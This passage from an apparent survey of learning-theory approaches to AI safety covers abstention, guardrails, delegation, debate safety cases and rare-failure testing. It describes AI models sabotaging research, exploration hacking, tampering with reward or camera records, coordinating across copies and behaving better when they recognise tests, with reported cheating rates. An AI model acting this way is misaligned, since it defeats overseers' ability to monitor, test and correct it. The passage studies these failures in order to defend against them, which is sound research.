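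These saboteurs misbehaved far more often than the altered function in the backdoor game. If a model misbehaved on one ordinary input in a million, 2,100 random conversations would have about a 0.2% chance of including an example. Auditors can improve these odds by choosing prompts that seem likely to provoke misbehaviour, as Treutlein and colleagues' auditors did. But they need some idea of what the trigger looks like, and a model that recognised the audit as a test could still behave well.

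## Acting safely on unfamiliar inputs by abstaining or asking

An auditor has to guess in advance which inputs will make a model misbehave, but a model that is allowed to abstain can decline to act on an unfamiliar input when it receives one. Abstaining can give guarantees even for inputs that never occurred in training, for which low training error alone guarantees nothing. A model that always abstains is safe but useless, so a theorem about abstention has to bound both mistakes and unnecessary abstentions.

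### A batch of arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let an adversary choose any test inputs. The learner fits a classifier h to n labelled examples drawn independently from a distribution P. The adversary, who knows h, then picks n test inputs. The learner sees all of them without labels and decides which to classify with h and which to reject. One function in a known class of VC dimension d determines the correct labels in both training and testing.

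The learner must be allowed to reject inputs because its training examples might all be copies of one input, which would reveal little about any other. It must see the whole batch because the adversary can find a single input on which h is wrong and repeat it. Suppose the target labels one interval of a line 1 and everything else 0, and every training example is labeled 0. The interval could lie in any gap between training examples. A thousand test inputs in one narrow gap would be suspicious, although a single one would not. The learner can predict 0 in every gap that contains at most k test inputs and reject the inputs in all other gaps. The interval lies in only one gap, so at most k predictions are wrong.

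Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class:

1. It looks for a function in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on many test inputs that it has not yet rejected, making up more than a fraction ε of the batch.
2. It rejects every input on which the two functions disagree.
3. It repeats these steps until no such function is left.

The target function agrees with h on every training example. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the algorithm could still choose the target in step 1, so it would not have stopped. The error rate is therefore at most ε. This argument requires realizability but no assumption about where the data come from.

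Random training data are needed only to bound the number of rejections. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. No round rejects a training example. A rule built from so few functions that accepts all n training examples will probably accept nearly all new draws from P. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner rejects at most about a fraction d/(nε) of those draws.

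The bounds on errors and rejections are equal when ε is about √(d/n). With d = 10 and a million examples each for training and testing, Goldwasser and colleagues' formula gives about 2% for both bounds. With 10,000 examples each, it gives 17%. Ordinary learning from i.i.d. data achieves an error of order d/n, but they proved that the slower √(d/n) rate is unavoidable in this setting for some classes.

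The learner doesn't need to know P or the distribution Q of the test inputs, but if Q and P do not overlap, it may reject everything. If Q is σ-smooth relative to P, the learner rejects inputs from Q at most 1/σ times as often as inputs from P. For example, when σ = 0.01, a learner that rejects 0.1% of inputs from P rejects at most 10% of inputs from Q. For a learner that must always answer, the same numbers gave a 10% limit on errors, so abstaining replaces potential errors with rejections.

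Goldwasser and colleagues tried a variant of the algorithm on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on lower-case letters, then tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters, and separately on a batch in which an adversary had repeated misclassified letters many times. The variant classified accurately, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals in the first test and the adversary's letters in the second.

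Errors in the labels weaken the guarantee. If even the best function in the class mislabels a fraction η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. Ignoring constants, that is 10% when η is 1%.

### Inputs inserted into a random stream

A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar road sign has to respond without waiting to collect similar signs. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a learner that must likewise respond to one input at a time. In each round, an adversary either lets the input be drawn from a fixed distribution D or inserts any input it chooses. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label, but it never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, while an abstention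 counts only if the input came from D.

With thresholds, the learner never makes a mistake if it abstains whenever an input falls in the gap where the labels so far do not settle the answer. Inserted inputs have correct labels, so they can only narrow the gap. By the earlier calculation for i.i.d. inputs, the expected number of unnecessary abstentions in a million rounds is therefore at most 29. The adversary who keeps halving the gap does no harm here, because the learner is not penalized for abstaining on inserted inputs.

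For richer classes, a learner that abstains whenever it is uncertain can be far too cautious. If the target may label two separate intervals 1, a second interval could lie between any two examples labelled 0. Goel and colleagues suggest that the learner predict 0 between two neighbouring examples labelled 0, predict 1 between two labelled 1, and abstain otherwise. Each mistake reveals a separate interval of 1s the learner did not know about, so the learner makes at most two mistakes.

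For a general class of VC dimension d, the learner tracks a probability ρₖ. This is the chance that the functions that still fit the data can label k fresh draws from D in every possible way. The learner starts with k = d and treats each input as follows:

1. It works out what ρₖ would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1.
2. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that gives the larger value.
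3. After seeing the label, it lowers k by 1 if ρₖ has fallen to T⁻ᵏ or less, where T is the number of rounds.

When the learner makes a mistake, the true label gives the smaller value, so ρₖ falls by more than 40%. This can happen only a limited number of times before k drops, so the total number of mistakes is at most about d² log₂ T, however many inputs the adversary inserts. Draws from D rarely cause an abstention, because if both labels often left ρₖ high, ρₖ₊₁ would also be high, and it is already almost zero. The expected number of unnecessary abstentions is at most 6d. For d = 10 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 2,000 mistakes and 60 unnecessary abstentions.

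Here too, the limit on mistakes holds for any sequence of inputs with realizable labels, and the i.i.d. draws matter only for the limit on abstentions. But the learner has to know D to calculate ρₖ. It can't simply estimate D from past inputs, because the adversary chose some of them and the learner can't tell which. Goel and colleagues could avoid the need to know D only for certain classes, including those of VC dimension 1.

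*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removed the requirement for every class of finite VC dimension d, provided the adversary is oblivious. Over T rounds, its learner makes at most on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) unnecessary abstentions, for any α the user chooses up to 1/3. With α = 1/4, both bounds grow as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and d².

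Yu and Blanchard proved that, for a certain class of VC dimension 1, an adversary can force any learner to make an expected T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 unnecessary abstentions over T rounds, for any α from 0 to 1. With α = 1/2 and a million rounds, that means at least 31 mistakes or 500 unnecessary abstentions. Not knowing the distribution therefore makes a learner do much worse, as it does with smoothed data. Yu and Blanchard give similar guarantees against adaptive adversaries for linear classifiers and some other classes, but the general case is open.

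### Agents that ask a demonstrator

An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so one early mistake can take it far from anything it has seen. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) addresses this problem for an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The environment never resets, and training never ends because the agent may hand any decision to the demonstrator.

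The agent has a countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it ranks the models by weight. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if one leading model gives braking 70% and steering 30%, and the only other one gives them 60% and 40%, the agent brakes 60% of the time, steers 30% of the time and asks 10% of the time.

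The argument requires the true model to stay in the leading group. If the true model's prior weight is w, it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% when w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000. This bound holds because one divided by the true model's weight does not rise on average, so the weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value.

While the true model is in the group, the agent's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. If the agent asks with probability θ, each action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. These factors multiply over time. Suppose that θ is at most 1% at each of 1,000 steps, and that the demonstrator would cause some accident once in a million runs. The accident's probability is then at most

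1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ / 10⁶ ≈ 2%.

Cohen and colleagues' general theorems also have to cover the early steps, when the agent asks often, and they are much weaker. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. So the chance of asking goes to zero, although the agent may ask infinitely many questions in total. In a toy example, the agent recommended restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. The theorem's bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it does not explain why the agent did so well.

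The bound on harmful events has the same weakness. If an event has probability p when the demonstrator acts alone, the bound on its probability under imitation shrinks only in proportion to 1/(ln(1/p))³ as p falls. With two actions, 1,000 steps and the values of w and α above, the bound drops below 1 only if p is less than 10^(−158 million). In practice, the bound is informative only about things the demonstrator would never do.

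All these results assume realizability, which here means the true demonstrator is on the agent's list. The list can include every policy a computer program can carry out, but then w may be tiny, and α has to be even smaller. Cohen and colleagues name this assumption and the choice of α as the main weaknesses.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's action if it might be too dangerous. The guardrail has a countable list of theories about the world and updates their weights by Bayes' theorem. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail needs an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, even though that theory has not been identified.

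The i.i.d. theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from one distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability as its estimate. After some finite number of observations, the estimate is never lower than the true probability, because the true theory eventually has the greatest weight. Suppose its weight is 0.6 and its probability of harm is 10%, which gives a product of 0.06. Any theory with a larger product has a smaller weight, so its probability of harm must be above 10%.

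The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and the guardrail can fail before that number is reached. Suppose the true theory has weight 0.1 and puts the risk at 50%, while a false theory has weight 0.9 and puts it at 10%. Multiplying weight by risk gives 0.05 for the true theory and 0.09 for the false one, so the guardrail would use the false theory's estimate of 10%.

Their other theorem drops the i.i.d. assumption, so observations may depend on earlier ones and on the agent's own actions. The guardrail forms a leading group of theories in the same way as the imitator and uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the group. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds this value, from the first observation onwards. A guarantee with δ above zero may be the best available for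 any physical agent. The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* points out that cosmic rays could, with some tiny probability, corrupt an agent's memory in whatever way would make it dangerous.

Without the i.i.d. assumption, the true theory may never gain most of the weight. Suppose two theories start with equal weight. The first observation is 1 with probability 1% under the true theory and 100% under the false one, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the first observation is 1, the true theory's weight falls to about 1% and stays there. With i.i.d. data, two different theories keep making different predictions, so later observations would correct the misleading start. Without this correction, the guardrail has to keep taking into account theories with little weight, including false ones that predict harm.

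Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a set threshold counted as harm and ended the game. With α close to 0, the second rule blocked almost every action, so there was little harm and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and harm was frequent. A 90% guarantee would require α to be below about 1/10,000, and the test suggests that a value this low would make the agent nearly useless. The first rule was about as cautious as the second with a low α, although the data in this game were not i.i.d.

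For larger values of α, the second rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the rule usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

The second theorem can also help prevent tampering. Under one theory, the harm signal means that harm has occurred, and under another, it means that the system has recorded harm. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so ordinary data can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, both will very probably stay in the leading group until the recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

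### When the true hypothesis is missing

Neither theorem holds if the true theory has no prior weight. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but one theory favours heads and the other favours tails by the same amount. The posterior then swings between them, and each theory's weight comes close to 1 infinitely often. More generally, i.i.d. data favour the theories that come closest to predicting the observations, and these can still be wrong about harm.

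A larger leading group doesn't solve this problem. If every theory on the list treats a dangerous action as safe, the guardrail will allow it even with the smallest α. The imitator asks only when its models disagree, so it won't ask if they all make the same error. Goel and colleagues also state that their method relies strongly on realizability.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Each hypothesis assigns an action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is called a credal set if it is closed and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). The learner values an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

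Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with a probability that may change from round to round but always lies between 40% and 60%. Judged by its worst case, the machine is worth 0.4 per round, so a second machine that always pays 1 with probability 50% is better. The learner doesn't know at first which hypothesis is correct, but it has to earn nearly as much as the best action guarantees under the correct one. If the first machine happens to pay 60% of the time throughout, a learner that plays the second has no regret in this sense, although it could have earned more.

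*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that the sigma-smooth distributions also form a credal set, so a smoothed adversary is a special case. In smoothed online learning the learner knows the set in advance, whereas here it has to learn it. But its standard here is easier to meet, because it competes with a worst-case value rather than with the best hypothesis in hindsight.

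This only weakens the realizability assumption. The learner no longer needs an exact description of the world on its list, but one of its sets must still contain the true distribution. A set of every possible distribution always contains the true one, but it guarantees only the worst conceivable reward. A useful set has to exclude some distributions, and the guarantee fails if one of those is the true one.

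Infra-Bayesianism is a broader theory of learning built on this idea. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* leaves open how to extend its results to agents whose actions change their environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements worst-case planning for such agents in a finite setting. In this implementation, each distribution also has a constant that the agent adds to the expected reward.

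### Irreversible mistakes

Planning for the worst case does not tell an agent which untested action is safe. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible environments. In one, action a earns a reward of 1 in every round, while a single use of action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, and a wrong guess traps it in the zero-reward state. If a credal set contains both environments, each action has a worst-case value of 0.

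Most guarantees in reinforcement learning rely on assumptions that rule out this problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that learning by trial and error works only if no mistake is irreparable. Some theorems assume that the agent can always recover, and others assume that time is divided into episodes that each start afresh. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for episodic guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter.

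Kosoy's agent can instead delegate a decision to an adviser, who acts in its place. The adviser must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the adviser. At regular intervals, the agent samples a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it has not discarded, the adviser might take that action. Since the adviser never enters traps, an action that passes this test is safe under all of those hypotheses. If the action fails, the agent delegates. The remaining risk is that the agent discards the true hypothesis, since it drops any that become very improbable.

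An agent of this kind can end up much better than its adviser, who may choose the best action only 1% of the time, whereas an imitator at best matches its demonstrator. For an agent that plans over about H steps and has N hypotheses, the average loss per step is at most of order

N^(3/2) / H^(1/4),

leaving out factors that depend on the adviser, the environment and log N. The number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4). But with ten hypotheses and a million steps, this expression is about 1, the largest loss possible. It takes 10¹² steps to bring it down to 3%.

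The theorem covers only finite numbers of states and hypotheses. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states by letting the agent apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones. The paper proves that the agent's regret and number of questions can both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are permanent.

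### The costs of abstaining and asking

The most obvious objection to these methods is that they can be too cautious. A theory that an action is harmless until next year and catastrophic from then on will fit any data collected this year. If that theory is in the leading group, the guardrail will block the action when the new year begins, and the developers can't refute the theory without taking the risk. Bengio and colleagues list limiting excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. This would help only with actions the mentor takes, so the guardrail could still block other useful ones.

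Declining to act may also be dangerous. Goldwasser's and Goel's theorems count unnecessary abstentions but do not cover what happens after the system abstains. This makes sense for a filter that passes doubtful images to a moderator. But a car that hands control to its driver at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres if the driver takes ten seconds to respond. In Bengio and colleagues' game, the episode ended if the guardrail blocked every action. A real system may be unable to stop this way, and if every option, including stopping, exceeds the permitted risk, a rule that only blocks actions does not specify which one to take.

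Slow answers can also break an assumption behind the bound on harmful events. Cohen and colleagues assume that an action has the same effect whether the agent or the demonstrator chooses it, but the situation may change before the answer arrives. Even rare questions can overwhelm the people who answer them. A system that makes a million decisions a day and asks for help with 1% of them will ask 10,000 questions daily.

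The human may also be wrong. Cohen and colleagues compare the imitator only with its demonstrator, so their result gives no useful limit on accidents that the demonstrator would often cause. Kosoy assumes that the adviser avoids traps in every state the agent could reach. This is hardest to believe for unfamiliar situations, where people also have little experience. A comment on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* describes a version in which the adviser has a small probability of losing long-term value. It also proposes keeping the agent's behaviour close to the adviser's, so that if the adviser loses value slowly, the agent will too. However, a stricter requirement to stay close gives the agent less room to improve on the adviser's choices.

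## Average guarantees and single catastrophic errors

The agents in the previous section could hand a hard decision to a person who knew what to do. This stops working when an AI system does research that people can't check in full. One proposal, called debate, is to have a second AI system criticise the work, so that people need to judge only small points of disagreement. Theorems about debate limit how often the system is wrong, but not how much damage one wrong answer can do.

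### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The argument has four claims, each with its own assumption about the data.

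| Claim | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | The debaters' own attempts include the strategies that earn the most reward |
| Such debaters are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | Questions come from a fixed distribution, and human judges make few systematic errors on them |
| The error rate stays low in use | Inputs may change, but debate scores every new action and developers soon retrain on the results |
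| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Each error may be as harmful as possible, but a disaster takes many of them |

The first assumption is unusual because the learner produces its own data. A model could avoid trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Random questions do not protect against this. Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the agent should be able to find, but they say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

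### How debate limits the error rate

In the original form of debate, one AI system breaks the argument for its answer into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. A dishonest debater can exploit these rules. Suppose the question is whether a number is prime, and it is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but no known method finds the factors quickly. The dishonest debater answers "prime", divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

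Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims.
3. The prover picks one claim and bets that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim, until human judgement settles the last bet.

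With ten intervals, the estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will usually pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. Repeating the trick produces an error of only about 0.01 in the next round, so the prover gains very little.

The theorem combines a worst-case opponent with average-case questions. An honest prover does well against any estimator, however powerful. Against any prover, some estimator with limited extra computing power can keep the prover's average reward low. But the questions come from a fixed distribution, and the theorem shows that the prover answers a random question correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

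This conclusion requires that the prover be able to answer every smaller claim in its argument correctly, and that the argument be stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority could flip only if at least a quarter of these favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4.

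Both conditions have to hold on nearly all questions. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, which lets an honest prover recover its earlier losses at the end. As a result, the reward for the original answer is small in comparison, and each condition may fail on at most a fraction

ε/ρ^(d+1)

of questions, where d is the depth of the argument. For an error rate of one in 10,000, ε is 1/50,000. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, each condition may fail on no more than about one question in 200 million. The bound on the estimator's extra computation also contains a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶, although training might find a cheaper strategy than the one in the proof.

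The protocol rejects unstable arguments, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability differently.

Human judgement is another source of error. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to average out over training, but systematic ones would not. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last claim would not notice.

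### Retraining when the inputs change

The debate theorem covers only questions from the training distribution. To keep the error rate low on other questions, Buhl and colleagues use debate to score the agent's actions during use and retrain the agent on the results. They take this idea from *low stakes alignment* (2021), where Christiano argues that a system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change but will adapt if training continues.

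Let c be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of order

c k √T.

With k = 100, this is about 316,000c over ten million decisions, or 0.03c per decision. Over ten billion decisions, the average falls to 0.001c per decision. As in online learning, the inputs can be arbitrary.

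Theorists can prove such bounds for standard training methods when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where training could get stuck). Neural networks' loss functions aren't convex, but Christiano expects similar bounds to hold, because any weakness in the training method would also limit the aligned system used for comparison.

Even when average damage is low, a single decision can do the full damage c. Christiano therefore calls a situation low-stakes only if ck, the damage that can occur before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake. In the example with ten million decisions, the bound is informative only if no single decision can destroy more than about 1/316,000 of the total value. An AI system that could seize control or corrupt its own training before the next update would be in a high-stakes setting.

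Low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, and people can't understand the purpose of any step. Retraining would not help, because people would keep rewarding the wrong steps. Buhl and colleagues account for such errors by adding a term of order cε′T to the bound, where ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. If ε′ is 1/10,000, this term is 1,000c after ten million decisions and 100,000c after a billion. The average loss per decision therefore never falls below about ε′c.

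### A thousand errors in ten million actions

An agent with an average error rate of one in 10,000 makes about 1,000 errors in ten million actions, and the harm they do depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the agent takes these actions in 1,000 runs of 10,000 actions each, and sabotaging a run takes ten errors. If the errors are independent, a run contains one error on average. The chance that a particular run contains ten or more is about one in nine million, and the chance that any of the 1,000 runs does is about one in 9,000. But an agent that concentrated its errors could sabotage 100 runs at the same average error rate.

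The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, which an average over all runs does not provide. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining to maintain the error rate and on resetting the datacentre to prevent coordination between runs. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset and that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

Developers would use the agent's final paper only if it passed several separate debates, and this extra check also depends on the debates' errors being independent. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five independent debates only once in 100,000 times. But if the same bad argument persuaded the judge every time, five debates would be no better than one.

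In a high-stakes setting, the last two claims in the table fail because one error is enough to cause a catastrophe, and retraining comes too late to prevent it. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the agent takes them. AISI treats this as an open problem, along with how to restrict what a system can do when debate fails.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the wider literature on alignment safety cases for justifying systems after developers have built them. In established safety-critical industries, the safety case guides how engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly meets this standard, since it specifies both the training method and the datacentre, but Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

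### What clean tests can establish

Could testing show that a catastrophic error is rare enough? If a system's failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a system fails each independent test with probability p, its chance of passing all n tests falls below 5% once pn exceeds about 3. So after n tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000, and a system with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in ten million uses.

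Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 billion. Even at one cent each, three billion tests would cost $30 million, and the developers would have to start again after any change to the model that might affect the result.

These figures assume that the test inputs are random draws from the distribution of inputs in use. If the inputs in use are only σ-smooth relative to the test inputs, the number of tests required grows by the usual factor of 1/σ. With σ = 0.01, the three billion tests become 300 billion.

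### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only success or failure loses information about near misses. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic instead estimated the probability that a model would give a particular harmful response to each test query. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest tends to rise as the number of queries grows. Their method, drawn from extreme value statistics, assumes that this rise follows a regular pattern.

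Let p be the largest probability of the harmful response found for any query so far. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 20 after 1,000 queries, so that p is about two in a billion, and 14 after 10,000 queries. The factor is then 0.7. After a million queries, −ln p should be about 6.9, so the worst query would produce the harmful response about once in 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict harmful behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used. The behaviours included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power.

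The forecast assumes that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and that the pattern continues beyond the observed data. A hidden trigger can break the second assumption, because the probabilities for ordinary queries may not indicate what happens when the trigger appears.

Importance sampling doesn't require the pattern to continue. A tester draws inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes every failing input exactly 10,000 times as likely, 300,000 tests without a failure are as informative as three billion on the original distribution. But if the altered distribution leaves out some kind of failing input, the estimate can be too low with no sign of it in the test results.

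Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared this method with extrapolation in 2024. They estimated the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models, using 65,536 model runs for each estimate. These probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the models' internal values, and both were better than ordinary sampling. The comparison used precisely specified input distributions, which developers don't have for real users' inputs.

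### Tests that a model can recognise

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility may still behave normally. But suppose a model recognised 96% of tests and never failed those, while failing in 1% of all other cases. Out of 1,000 tests, about 40 would go unrecognised, and there would be a 67% chance that testers saw no failures. If they saw no failures, they would conclude that the failure rate was below 0.3%, when in use it was 1%. If the model recognised every test, running more tests would not reveal the failures.

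Evidence on whether models act on such recognition is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the behaviour of six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate. Describing the test's purpose changed the rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting it in opposite directions.

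*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reacted more strongly. Models were given a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the test measures, so this result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low rate in obvious tests may be misleading. However, peralice calls the findings very tentative.

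Developers can also look for signs inside a model that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can use these figures to correct the test results.

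Hsu and Arnesen have begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. Data from real use come from the right distribution, at least until that distribution changes, but they arrive too late to prevent a catastrophic error.

### The case for assuming the worst

If a model can choose when to misbehave, one response is to look for a training method that would be safe whatever the model turned out to be like. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes looking for such a method by proposing one and then trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he can, he rejects or changes the method.

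In one of Christiano's stories, an AI system predicts what cameras will record if it carries out a plan, and people choose between plans by watching the predicted videos. The system finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so that the videos look excellent. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the method because the story is plausible.

In 2021, ARC turned a similar story into a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. A system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Researchers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal state, using cases in which people know the answer. A reporter that reveals what the system knows would fit these examples, but so would one that says what a person would believe after watching the video. The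 two give different answers when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and people label those cases wrongly.

More random labelled examples of the same kind would not distinguish the two reporters. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which different combinations of values and planning explain all of a person's behaviour. A solution needs something other than those labels, such as a reason for training to favour the honest reporter.

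Christiano gives several reasons for working this way. It is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher can reject bad ideas quickly. Simple imaginary cases are enough for this, and a method that survives them may also work for AI systems that nobody can yet foresee. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure. Even a failed search might identify the cases that make alignment hard.

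The case for assuming the worst is stronger for a deployed model than for the training process. A misaligned model might search for gaps in its safeguards, so closing 99 gaps out of 100 may achieve little. The training process, by contrast, isn't searching for a harmful model. If it picked a model without favouring dangerous ones, the risk would depend on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the risk would be 0.1%.

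People also assume the worst to get a more general solution, as cryptographers do when they design codes as though someone were reading every message. When many things could go wrong, unlikely failures may deserve attention even without an adversary. With 100 independent dangers, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is 63%.

### Methods that fail only in the worst case

Christiano's approach could reject a good method, because a method that fails in some plausible story might still work on every model that training actually produces. Some of his stories involve networks that simulate physics at a very low level or deduce everything from a list of axioms, and he agrees that real networks would not learn anything so simple. Critics also argue that most worst-case assumptions make a problem unsolvable, whereas assumptions based on experiments may still hold for much more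 capable systems.

Christiano replies that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or physical simulation, even if their thinking as a whole is messy. He knows of no alignment method that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning. He also drops stories that turn out to be inconsistent, such as one in which a computer simulates the world in full physical detail, which is impossible if the simulation has to include the computer itself. But he found that the same difficulty returned when the model used a less detailed description of the world that was still unfamiliar to people.

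This reply does not establish how often training would produce the models in his stories. Suppose 999 of 1,000 training runs in the vault example produced the honest reporter. The method would be very useful, especially in a low-stakes setting, but Christiano would reject it for one bad run. Researchers could estimate this proportion in experiments where they know the truth but train the reporter on labels from people who don't. To apply the result to a more capable model, they would have to assume that its training favours the honest reporter as strongly. Christiano put the chance that theory will yield no major insights at about 50%, and he recommends doing theoretical and experimental work in parallel.

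## Which assumption fits each stage of training a language model

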